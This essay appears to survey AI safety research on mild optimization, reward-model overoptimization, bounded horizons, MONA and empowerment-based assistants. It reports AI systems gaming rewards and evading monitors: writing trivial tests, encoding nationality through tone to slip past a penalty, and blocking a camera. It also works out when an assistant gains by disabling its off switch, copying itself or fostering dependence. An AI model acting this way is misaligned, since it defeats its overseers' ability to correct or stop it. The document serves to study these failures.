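Developers who train language models on human ratings already use a form of mild optimization. They train a *reward model* to predict the ratings, then train the language model to score highly on it, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual penalty is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is to give a response than the starting model was, averaged over the new model's responses.

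Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this training goes too far. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimized a language model harder against a small reward model, its score from the small model kept rising, but its score from the large one rose and then fell. They also generated *n* responses and kept the one the small model scored highest. This makes any response at most *n* times as likely as before, so the quantilizer's bound applies with *n* in place of 1/*q*. In their experiments the KL penalty worked much like stopping the training early, and it did not noticeably improve the large model's score at a given distance from the starting model.

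*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) later proved that a KL penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. A policy can then get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while being no more useful than that model.

Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates a response by more than *t* points is 1/*t*³. The chance of an overrating of more than a million points is then 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that gives such responses a probability of one in a thousand, and otherwise copies the starting model, gains at least 1,000 points on average. Its KL divergence is only about 0.05 bits, because these responses make up a thousandth of its output and the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the increase in their probability. If the chance of a large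 error instead fell exponentially with its size, the divergence would grow roughly in proportion to the gain, and the KL penalty would limit the gain. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of existing reward models looked light-tailed, so the problem is more of a concern for future rewards than for current ones.

Measuring human power in bits helps somewhat, since a logarithm shrinks extreme counts. If the number of outcomes has a heavy tail, the tail of its logarithm falls off exponentially. But the Boltzmann policy raises 2 to the power of the score, which undoes the logarithm. When β is larger than the exponent at which high-scoring options thin out, the extreme options dominate again.

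Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replaced the KL penalty with one that grows much faster. They call a reward an *r-correlated proxy* if it has a correlation *r* > 0 with the true reward over the situations and actions that a trusted policy produces. They count it as reward hacking when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the trusted policy does. If the gains are measured in standard deviations, their main theorem is

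$$G_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where χ² is the *chi-squared divergence*, which averages the ratio between the new and the trusted probabilities and subtracts 1. It uses the ratio itself, not its logarithm, so moving a little probability onto something almost impossible is very expensive. The policy in the heavy-tailed example would have a χ² of about 10¹².

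The theorem can be applied directly to quantilizers. In a single-step task, a quantilizer that keeps the top tenth of the trusted policy's actions by proxy score has χ² = 1/0.1 − 1 = 9. If the proxy scores follow a normal distribution, the top tenth averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. With *r* = 0.9, the penalty term is 1.31, so the true gain is at least about 0.5 standard deviations. With *r* = 0.8, the penalty rises to 1.8 and the guarantee disappears. Keeping only the top thousandth raises the proxy gain to about 3.4 standard deviations, but the penalty at *r* = 0.9 is then 13.8, so a guarantee under such strong selection requires *r* to be much closer to 1.

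Laidlaw and colleagues also changed the penalty to compare *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy takes each action in each situation over time, instead of the probability of each action in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy rewarded saving money on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the trusted policy by the usual comparison, yet the patients' glucose moved far outside the healthy range. The trusted policy earned a true reward of −72.6 thousand. Training without a penalty lowered this to −599 thousand, penalizing differences in actions lowered it slightly to about −74 thousand, and the occupancy penalty raised it to −47.6 thousand.

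An empowerment assistant could make the same kind of gradual change by taking over a little more of its user's work each week. No single week would look unusual, but after a year she could not manage without the assistant. Comparing occupancy would reveal this dependence if the trusted policy rarely led to it.

They also repeated the language-model experiment using one reward model as the true reward. The true reward was 16.37 for the starting model, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty. The two penalties gave similar results, so most of the benefit there came from having a penalty at all. They did not train a model directly on the large reward model, because with enough optimization the trained model could hack that one too.

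These figures use the best penalty weight in each case, chosen using the true reward, which real designers cannot observe. The theorem supplies a weight that depends on *r*. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, points to the same dependence: the weaker the correlation, the more strongly the penalty keeps the policy near the trusted one. For a human-power measure, designers would have to estimate *r* by comparing the measure with people's real power across a sample of ordinary behaviour, and for that they would need much of the judgment that the measure was meant to replace.

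### Choosing the behaviour to trust

Quantilizers and divergence penalties both keep the assistant near some trusted behaviour, so they can be no better than that behaviour. An even spread over 1,003 actions makes the arithmetic easy, but nobody would trust it in practice. A more natural choice is the behaviour of a conscientious human assistant.

Human assistants almost never sabotage an off switch, but they do talk people out of decisions, and consultants often arrange things so that clients keep needing them. Suppose an action drawn from the base distribution disables the switch once in 100,000 decisions, talks the user out of using it once in 200, and makes her dependent once in 100. If all three kinds of action are in the top tenth by score, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 chooses each of them ten times as often as a person would. It disables the switch 0.01 per cent of the time, talks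 her out of using it 5 per cent of the time, and makes her dependent 10 per cent of the time.

The base distribution also limits how much good the assistant can do. If a human assistant would think of an excellent plan once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would choose it at most once in 100,000. Taylor found that quantilizers also behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad expected results. If the trusted behaviour causes a catastrophe once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could cause one as often as once in 10,000.

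### Many decisions

The bound applies to a single choice. Over 100 independent decisions, a quantilizer that picks a trick 3 per cent of the time has about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one, compared with 89 per cent for the Boltzmann policy at β = 1. An assistant might make 100 decisions in a morning. The user can correct some harms, but a disabled off switch stays disabled, so a single bad choice can do lasting harm.

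Harm can also build up over a sequence of steps. Suppose that making the user dependent takes ten steps, that the trusted source takes each step with probability one in ten, and that each step is the highest-scoring option at that point. The trusted source completes the sequence once in ten billion attempts on average, but a quantilizer that applies *q* = 0.1 separately at every step always completes it. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers also do badly in repeated games.

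Designers could instead quantilize once, over complete plans for the whole year. The chance of the ten-step sequence would then be at most one in a billion. But the assistant would select only once for the entire year, so its plan would be about as good as the best year out of ten years of trusted behaviour. This is much safer than step-by-step quantilization but much less useful, and it needs a trusted distribution over whole years of behaviour, which is hard to obtain.

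### Whether a mild assistant would build a maximizer

An older idea is to build a *satisficer*, a system that accepts any plan whose expected score passes a threshold. The threshold alone does not make the system's behaviour mild, because an extreme plan also passes it. In the car-painting example, a plan that converts all reachable matter into pink cars has a better than 95 per cent chance of producing at least one.

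Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer able to change its own program can easily meet its target by turning itself into a maximizer. In one reader's example, Sally needs an expected nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she is offered 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer she will accept the 9, so before the toss she expects 8.5 and misses her target. If she first rewrites herself as a maximizer, she will refuse the 9 and meet her target with an expected 9. Other readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that it would then have no reason to do anything else either.

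Some researchers have proposed agents that aim for a range instead of a minimum. *Aspiration-Based Non-Maximizing AI Agent Designs* argues for systems that do not rely on maximizing any objective, and presents them as a complement to quantilizers. With a target of 2.5 to 3.5 bits, ordinary help would qualify and all three tricks would score too high. But if the target applies to the average score, a plan that disables the switch half the time and otherwise leaves the user with nothing she can do also qualifies, because it averages 3 bits. The designers also have to set the range, and one that is right on an ordinary day might rule out the help she needs in an emergency.

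Quantilizers do better on this question because they won't often hand a task to a maximizer unless doing so is common in the base distribution. How common it is depends on the work. A human gardener almost never builds an optimizer, but programmers run optimization software constantly, and a programming assistant that imitates them will too. Arbital's entry makes the broader point that strong optimization can enter systems that merely accept good-enough solutions, without anyone deciding to build a maximizer, because at many steps in a calculation taking the best candidate is as easy as taking a random good one.

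The Boltzmann assistant has no special protection against building a maximizer. If doing so counts as one more option worth 6 bits, the assistant does it about 0.8 per cent of the time at β = 1, which gives a 54 per cent chance of at least one occurrence in 100 decisions. The assistant's mildness would not restrain the maximizer once it was built.

### The temptation to optimize harder

Someone has to choose β, *q* or the weight on the divergence penalty, and in practice they will adjust it in response to results. On the list of 1,000 ordinary actions and three tricks, raising β from 1 to 4 increases the average measured power of the user from 3.06 bits to 5.65. A developer who judged the assistant by its score would see a large improvement, but couldn't tell from the score that almost all of the gain came from the tricks. Similarly, in Gao and colleagues' curves, the small reward model's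 score keeps rising after the large model's has begun to fall.

A setting that produces useless behaviour is annoying and easy to notice, while one that is too strong may look excellent for a long time. Competition would also push towards stronger settings if users preferred the assistant that got more done. This weakness is in how people would use mild optimization, not in the mathematics, but the reply depends on people choosing the setting well and then leaving it alone.

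### Mildness and patches together

Mild optimization makes patches work better. With all three tricks penalized by 4 bits and the hidden copy unpenalized at 5.58 bits, a maximizer always makes the copy. At β = 1, the Boltzmann assistant makes the copy 0.6 per cent of the time and uses one of the penalized tricks 0.14 per cent of the time, compared with a combined 2.8 per cent without patches. At β = 4, however, it makes the copy 56 per cent of the time, so combining patches with mild optimization works only when β is low.

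Mild optimization can also make a broad penalty safer. A system that tries to reduce its measured impact to exactly zero may do strange things to remove the last fraction, and it will find any subtle flaw in the formula. The Arbital entry recommends combining a mild optimizer with a low-impact penalty and a small, clear goal, because each may fail in ways the others limit. A human-like base distribution would almost never produce Armstrong's self-dismantling helper, an elaborate construction that evades the penalty on an assistant's own power, so a quantilizer built on that distribution would seldom find it.

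Patches are more useful against familiar tricks. Designers can predict that an assistant might talk its user out of stopping it or make her dependent on it, since people do both to each other. In the human-like example above, penalties that push these two options below the top tenth reduce the chance of a trick from 15 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. A harmful strategy gets past both defences when it is common among people but missing from the designers' list. If human assistants leave out one of the user's alternatives in one decision out of 50, and the omission scores in the top tenth, the quantilizer will leave one out 20 per cent of the time.

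## Bounded horizons as a reply

An assistant that disables its off switch usually gains nothing until its user would otherwise have switched it off. Hiding a copy of itself or making the user dependent on it also benefits it only later. Designers could therefore make the assistant's objective count only the near future. An assistant whose objective ignores next month has no reason to arrange next month in its favour, even by a method that nobody thought to penalize.

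### Ways to bound a horizon

Empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it already has a limit, the number of steps *n*. If *n* is 3, a room that takes four steps to reach adds nothing to the score. But *n* limits how far ahead the measure follows the person's actions, not how far ahead the assistant plans. An assistant that added up its user's three-step empowerment over ten years would have a reason to keep itself running for all ten. Heitzig and Potham set the two limits separately, with one discount factor for the person's goals and another for the assistant's concern with later power.

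A discount factor never reduces the weight of later events to zero. At γ = 0.6, something ten steps away still counts for about 0.6 per cent of its value, so a large enough gain can matter from any distance. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses one factor both to discount later scores and to set how far ahead to measure an action's effects. It measures them at a randomly chosen future state, which at γ = 0.9 is about ten steps away on average but more than twenty steps away 12 per cent of the time.

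Designers can also divide the assistant's work into episodes and give no weight to anything that happens after the current episode ends. The horizon then shrinks as the end approaches.

### When disabling the switch pays

Suppose a person has 6 bits of power in each period with her assistant's help and 3 bits without it. Before every period after the first, there is a 10 per cent chance that she switches the assistant off for good. The assistant can disable the switch now, which reduces her power by 1 bit in the current period. She would have switched it off by the second period with a 10 per cent chance, so disabling the switch gives her an average of 0.3 more bits in that period. By the third period the chance is 19 per cent, so the average gain in that period is 0.57 bits.

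| Periods counted | Gain from disabling, in bits | Gain after the 1-bit cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.70 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.13 |
| 4 | 1.68 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 2.71 | 1.71 |

An assistant that counts three periods leaves the switch alone, and one that counts four disables it. If the assistant counts an unlimited future but discounts it, the gain is

$$\sum_{k \ge 0} 3\gamma^k\,(1 - 0.9^k) = \frac{0.3\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)(1-0.9\,\gamma)}$$

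which exceeds the cost of 1 bit once γ passes about 0.6. With a working day of eight periods and no credit for anything afterwards, disabling pays in any of the first five periods and in none of the last three. That is little comfort, because a switch disabled in the morning is still disabled in the afternoon.

The same figures apply to every other way of keeping the assistant running. Neither talking the user out of switching it off nor making a hidden copy can gain more over three periods than disabling the switch does. An assistant with a three-period horizon therefore ignores any such method that would lose more than 0.87 bits, whether or not the designers know about it.

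However, the safe horizon depends on the immediate loss from disabling the switch. If a more capable assistant could disable it at a loss of a quarter of a bit, doing so would be worthwhile over two periods, or at any discount factor above about 0.36. Better help also raises the gain from disabling the switch, because more is lost when the help stops. Only a one-period horizon makes this gain zero for every version of the assistant.

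### A discount that does not act as a cut-off

Lowering the discount factor affects some objectives less than others. For example, the assistant that Heitzig and Potham describe keeps the same choice probabilities when the same delay applies to every option.

Suppose one plan leaves a person with 6 bits, another leaves her with 3, and everything in both is delayed by 100 steps. At a discount factor of 0.99, about 37 per cent of the value remains after the delay, so an assistant that discounts the bits themselves compares 2.2 with 1.1. If it follows a Boltzmann policy with β = 1, its odds of choosing the better plan are about 2 to 1, down from 8 to 1 without the delay. After a delay of 1,000 steps, it barely distinguishes the plans.

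Heitzig and Potham's measure applies the discount to each goal's chance of success, before the squaring and the logarithm. Multiplying every chance by 0.37 therefore subtracts 2.9 bits from the person's power, whatever its starting value, so 6 bits becomes 3.1 and 3 bits becomes 0.1. The gap is still 3 bits and the odds are still 8 to 1. The later stages of the formula also shift both scores equally, so a low discount factor doesn't give the protection that a short horizon would.

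The result holds only if the delay applies to everything. Suppose instead that the person has 3 bits of power for the first 100 steps under both plans, and that one plan then raises her to 6 while the other keeps her at 3. Both totals include those first 100 steps, and the gap in long-term power is only about 0.6 bits (with ξ and η set to 1, and taking her power at each step as given), so discounting does limit the assistant's foresight here. But if one plan drops her to 0 bits after step 100 and the other keeps her at 3, the gap is still about 1.8 bits, because the measure gives so much weight to moments when people have little power.

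That weight also makes the off switch a bigger problem. With the same settings, the assistant scores higher on Heitzig and Potham's measure by disabling the switch once the horizon reaches three periods instead of four, and once the discount factor reaches about 0.46 instead of 0.6. Disabling the switch avoids the low-power periods that would follow if the user switched the assistant off.

### What a short horizon gives up

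Good help often takes time to produce a net gain too. A lesson might lower the user's empowerment by 1 bit now, because it takes up her time, and raise it by half a bit in every later period. It would break even over three periods and produce a net gain over four, which is also when disabling the switch starts to produce one. With discounting, the lesson produces a net gain only when γ is above two thirds, and at every such discount factor the assistant would also disable the switch. If the lesson added 2 bits per period, it would produce a net gain over two periods, and with a horizon of two or three the assistant would teach her without disabling the switch. A bounded horizon therefore works well when help produces a net gain sooner than control does, but education and savings are slow to produce one.

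Some advocates of empowerment argue that it is a good target only over a long horizon. People's goals have little in common over the next hour, when one person wants a meal and another wants to sleep, but over years or decades most goals come to depend on the same things, such as health, money and knowledge.

This has some formal support. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that raising effective empowerment guarantees people a minimum average reward, but only when the discount factor is close to 1. The proof also assumes that people's possible goals are spread evenly over the states of the world and that people can eventually reach every state. In a grid-world test by researchers at Oxford and DeepMind, an assistant with a short horizon blocked its partner's path to keep the partner out of a narrow tunnel with few options. With a longer horizon, the assistant moved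 aside and let the partner reach the reward at the far end.

The convergence argument is strongest for goals that lie far in the future. But disabling the switch is also most advantageous over long horizons, so designers who shorten the horizon for safety lose much of the reason for choosing empowerment. With a very long horizon, the assistant might also never favor its user spending her savings.

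A short horizon also leaves later harm out of the score. Suppose the assistant can either spend the user's savings on hired help, which gives her 7 bits for three periods and 0 bits after that, or keep to a budget that gives her 6 bits in every period. Over a three-period horizon, spending scores 21 bits and the budget scores 18, so the assistant spends. By the time the drop to 0 bits comes within its horizon, it has already spent some of the savings.

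A short horizon also gives the assistant no reason to protect the off switch. If the switch's wiring is in the way of a shelf, and removing it gives the user another tenth of a bit of empowerment today, the assistant removes it.

### Rewarding each step by an overseer's judgement

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose a method meant to keep the safety of a short horizon without losing all foresight. They start from the limits of patching, which works only if overseers notice the bad behaviour, can fix it without breaking the system, and can replace the running system, all before serious damage occurs. They expect overseers to miss more bad behaviour as systems learn strategies that people don't understand.

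Ordinary *reinforcement learning*, which trains a system by rewarding its actions, gives each action credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, gives an action credit only for its own step:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a}\,\big(r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\big)$$

Here *r*^I is the immediate reward and *r*^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer may think years ahead but must judge the action without observing its consequences. The system can therefore learn a long plan if the overseer sees how each step helps.

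MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which earning the undeserved reward takes at least two steps, such as disabling a switch to collect later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA system choosing an action has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. An ordinary system also has an incentive to control the later ones.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they were thorough. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary system was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged.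 The MONA system earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. The model's starting point was artificial, because the researchers had told it to program badly to leave room for improvement.

In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct answer every time and the applicant's finances predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a system that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The ordinary system scored higher, with almost no penalty, by writing more negative summaries for applicants of one nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary system's score fell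 sharply. The MONA system scored about 0.4 with or without the change.

This looks like a nearest unblocked strategy, since the penalty covered mentions of nationality and the system conveyed nationality through tone. But in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the system still used tone. They think the model was disinclined to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that the monitor failed to stop the trick, but not that the monitor caused it.

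The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole, and a camera that ended the game when it detected a box going in. Each box earned a point, but the researchers wanted only one in the hole. Systems with long horizons learned to block the camera with a box and then push both in. A system with a one-step horizon and accurate approval pushed in one box and stopped. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the system needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good results without the system blocking the camera. When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons were safe. Designers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the shortest way to cheat takes.

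These are small environments built to elicit the unwanted behavior, and the two with language models had only two steps. They are good evidence for the mechanism but weak evidence about long tasks.

### What the approval may depend on

Unlike a penalty, MONA gives unforeseen strategies no credit for their later effects unless the overseer thinks each step is a good one. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a system that learns to earn money by sending out malicious code, and a scanner that penalizes the code it detects. Ordinary training might teach the system to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Training with MONA would give it no incentive to do this, because compressing the code doesn't look like progress to the overseer.

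This protection depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In the loan setting, the researchers tried basing approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The system learned to influence the copy through the summary's tone, and the trick came back. In the extreme case, where the overseer plays out the whole task and rewards the result, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up in the grid setting, describes the cases between this and outcome-free approval as an open problem, since the guarantees may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes.

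An obvious way to build an empowerment assistant with MONA would be to use the human-power measure as the approval signal. After each action, designers would simulate the next ten periods and immediately reward the assistant for the resulting bits. In the off-switch example, disabling the switch would then earn about 9.5 bits more than leaving it alone, after subtracting its cost. The assistant would have the incentives of one with a ten-step horizon, even though its own horizon is one step. To avoid this, the approval has to come from someone who can recognize that disabling the switch is bad even though it scores well. That takes human judgement, although judging one step is easier than describing everything people value.

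The method also gives up good plans that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues' example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a mistake. They prove that if the approval reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the MONA system earns at least as much reward as the expert. So it can do better than imitation, though ordinary training will usually earn more of the measured reward. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought people could still detect and patch those systems' reward hacking.

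### Influence that fits inside the horizon

Some forms of influence raise the objective immediately. If the user is reaching for the off switch and the assistant can talk her out of it, she has 6 bits in the current period instead of 3. An assistant with a one-period horizon has a reason to do this, and a false warning about lost work might be enough. MONA doesn't prevent undesired actions that earn their reward in a single step. In the programming experiment, for instance, a system could still write a program that looked up the expected test answers. A system trained with MONA also has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer, by flattery or a misleading explanation. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps small enough for people to judge accurately, which is harder for a system that can cause a lot of harm in one step.

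A system can also make a user gradually dependent on it without planning to. Taking over a little more of her work gives her more time today, so even a system with the shortest horizon would favour doing it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a short-sighted system can stumble on the first half of a long trick if that half scores well on its own, but consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search. That is reasonable for elaborate tricks, which are hard to find by accident, but ordinary helpfulness can produce dependence.

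A trained system may also plan further ahead than its training objective rewards. Developers train language models to predict one token at a time, yet the models write coherent paragraphs. MONA removes the reward for multi-step tricks but does not guarantee that a system won't use them. A model that acquired lasting goals from other training may still pursue them.

Training can undo some of this. In the grid setting, the researchers started from a system that always blocked the camera, and MONA training taught it to stop. But the approval there favoured the intended behaviour over blocking the camera at each step, which gave the training a basis for correcting the system. It would have no such basis for correcting a long plan if every step looked as good to the overseer as the honest alternative.

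## Tests of empowerment objectives with weak assistants

Researchers have trained several assistants to increase people's power, and most helped as intended with few or no patches. All of them were far weaker than the strong optimizers that the nearest unblocked strategy argument is about, and most operated in very small environments. Only one research group repaired its objective after seeing a harm and then tested the repair.

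### One person in a simple world

In 2020, Du and colleagues put a simulated person in a grid with blocks too heavy for that person to move. The assistant could slide any block into a free neighbouring square. It could see the blocks and the person, but not the person's goal square. In one layout, two blocks trapped the person in a corner, and in the other, four blocks surrounded them at the centre. Some assistants inferred the goal from the person's moves, while others maximized the person's empowerment or a variance estimate of it that takes less computation. The researchers ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The average step counts in the table exclude failures.

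| Assistant | Success from the corner | Steps | Success from the centre | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Maximizes the variance estimate | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
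| Knows the goal | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |

The guessing assistants failed by putting a block on top of the goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new information, so nothing moved again. The empowerment assistant took longer but succeeded every time without a patch. The assistant that used the variance estimate also covered the goal occasionally.

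Myers and colleagues repeated the test with up to ten blocks in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. Their assistant learns its own estimate of the person's influence. Two predictors learn to recognize which later state followed a given moment. Both know the current state *s* and the assistant's action, but only one knows the person's action. The assistant's reward is then roughly

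$$r = \log_2 \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a_R, a_H)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a_R)}$$

where *s*⁺ is the state that actually followed, *a*_R is the assistant's action and *a*_H is the person's. If knowing which button the person pressed raises the probability of that state from 1/8 to 1, the reward is 3 bits.

With two blocks, this method and the variance estimate performed about equally well. On the harder grids, this method did much better, and the assistant using the variance estimate did worse than one that acted at random. The same thing happened in Overcooked, a cooking game in which a simulated cook prepares dishes and the assistant moves ingredients and plates around the kitchen.

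| Kitchen | Learned estimate | Guesses the cook's reward | Variance estimate | Acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant with the learned estimate waited for the cook to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, even though another was nearly full. It did this because its reward depends on what the cook's actions bring about.

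The variance estimate scored 5.1 in the cramped kitchen, which shows that an objective can work well in a small world and do harm in a slightly larger one. This is not a clear case of a system exploiting its objective, because the estimate is crude and may simply have favored the wrong actions once there were more objects to move.

Myers and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximized only the current step's reward. It did far worse than one with a discount factor of 0.9, which supports the concern that an assistant with a short horizon is much less helpful.

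The researchers also warn that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might hack its reward, since their method assumes that the assistant and the person share one view of the world. For example, a person might always walk to whichever of two tables has her lunch on it, with the lunch equally often on each. An assistant that can see the lunch already knows where she will go, so it learns nothing from her steps and its reward is zero. If it looks away from the tables, left and right become equally likely from its point of view, so it learns where she is going from her first step and its reward is 1 bit. Her power is the same in both cases. None of the tests gave an assistant this choice, so nobody knows whether one would learn to look away.

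Heitzig and Potham tested their measure in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* on a small grid with one robot and one person. The person wanted to reach a square behind a locked door but couldn't open it. The robot didn't know the person's goal, and its measure treated every open square as a possible goal. It learned by trial and error, keeping a table with one entry for each action in each situation. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the way. The last step matters most, because the robot would have blocked the person if it had stayed in the way. It learned to move from the effect on the person's power, without a separate reward for stepping aside.

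Heitzig and Potham's grid test could not have produced the behaviours that worry them. With only one person in the grid, the robot could not mislead anyone about what other people would do. The grid as they describe it also has no pause or destroy button to disable. They present the experiment as a proof of concept and call for tests in large environments with real people and for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

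### Tests with real people

Du and colleagues also tested a copilot for Lunar Lander, a game most people find very difficult, in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags. The copilot shares the controls and knows the craft's position, speed and tilt, but it can't see the flags and has to work from the pilot's last 20 commands. It earned a reward for landing at the right place, plus a bonus for the variance in where ten randomly steered flights would end up.

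The researchers first used simulated pilots with various defects. A pilot that gave the wrong command 30 per cent of the time landed successfully in 11.6 per cent of attempts when flying alone, 8.5 per cent with an ordinary copilot, and 30.7 per cent with the empowerment copilot. With a pilot that kept repeating its previous command, the empowerment bonus made almost no difference (37.3 per cent with it and 38.4 per cent without).

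Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, in an order that varied between players, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the empowerment copilot, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. They also rated the empowerment copilot as making parts of the task easier. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the craft at 4.7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the ordinary one, but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions asked. Several comments suggested that the empowerment copilot made the craft more stable but gave the player less control over the side thrusters.

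The bonus measures how widely the craft could travel from its current state under random steering, but not who is steering. A copilot can earn it by holding the craft steady for the pilot or by taking over some of the pilot's controls.

The study also shows that putting more weight on empowerment can hurt, since the copilot that kept hovering had too much weight on the bonus. The researchers tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated pilots and kept 0.001, where the pilots landed most often. That is a sensible way to choose a weight when success is easy to count. Designers of a home assistant have no such count, and if they did, they could train the assistant on it directly.

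The programming assistant described in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, which leaves decisions to the programmer, is the only one of these systems built on a language model. In a study with 18 participants, 14 (78 per cent) preferred it to a strong baseline assistant (one-sided *p* = 0.015). Participants accepted few suggestions from either assistant, but they accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often than the baseline's (about 8 per cent compared with 6 per cent). They also deleted 26 per cent less of the code they had accepted from it.

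*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* also reports a test on difficult programming problems in which another language model, Gemma-3-27B, played the programmer. This simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192 per cent higher with the trained assistant than with one fine-tuned in the ordinary way on human-written code.

These are the best results any empowerment method has produced with real users, and participants seem to have liked being left to make the decisions. They may have preferred the assistant partly because it interrupted them less, since it made 38 per cent fewer suggestions. But the study is not evidence about patches, because the assistant only imitates predictable text and the designers had nothing to penalize.

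### A bystander in the same grid

All of these tests involved one person. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) added a second. Its set of grid worlds, Disempower-Grid, contains a *user*, whom the assistant serves, and a *bystander*, who shares the space. Each person earns a reward for reaching a goal square, and in some grids must touch a key first. They do not compete, since both can stand on the same goal at once and neither reward depends on the other. But they can't walk through each other or move the blocks in the grids.

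The researchers first trained the two simulated people alongside an assistant that acted at random. They then fixed the people's behaviour and trained the assistant, which never sees anyone's goal. They tried four objectives, each of which imagines the user moving at random for a set number of steps:

- an approximation of empowerment, the mutual information between the user's moves and where the user ends up
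- the variance estimate that Du and colleagues used
- the number of different states the user could end up in
- the entropy of the final state, meaning how hard it is to predict

In the first grid, the assistant was a robot that could push or pull a neighbouring box. The user began stuck in a corner and the bystander in a hallway. The robot freed the user by pushing a box aside, which shut the bystander in the hallway. It could have pulled the box back but never did, because the bystander added nothing to its score. Yang and colleagues point out that the user would have been just as well off if the robot had stepped aside and left the box alone.

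In the second grid, the assistant could push blocks but not pull them. It helped the user less than in the first grid and harmed the bystander about as much. In the third, the assistant had no body, so it could not stand in anyone's way, but it could move any block by one square, and the bystander still lost power. In the fourth, it could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and it used this ability more and more as training went on, although it was not rewarded for freezing anyone. It presumably learned that a frozen bystander can't get in the user's way. In every grid, all four objectives raised the user's measured power and produced a statistically significant loss for the bystander.

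A robot that cannot pull still harms the bystander by blocking the hallway, and an assistant without a body still does so by using the blocks. This looks a little like a designer banning one method after another while the harm persists, but the grids had different layouts. The assistants also were not evading anything, because no objective penalized harming the bystander.

To find out how common the harm was, Yang and colleagues made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the key and the goal. They counted a layout as disempowering if the user's empowerment rose during training while the bystander's fell. This happened in 106 of the 110 layouts. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant could not push the box there. The result did not depend on the two people wanting the same square.

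The 96 per cent figure overstates how often this would happen elsewhere. Yang and colleagues designed the layouts by hand, and they say the harm requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway only one person can use at a time. They also started the user in a trap to maximise the contrast.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

The obvious repair is to make the assistant care about both people. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant on *joint empowerment*, the sum of the two measures:

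$$\mathcal{E}^{U+B} = I(A^U; S^U) + I(A^B; S^B)$$

Here *A* stands for a person's moves, *S* for the state those moves lead to, *U* for the user and *B* for the bystander. The researchers expected that this simple version would not solve the problem completely, and they were surprised by how well it worked.

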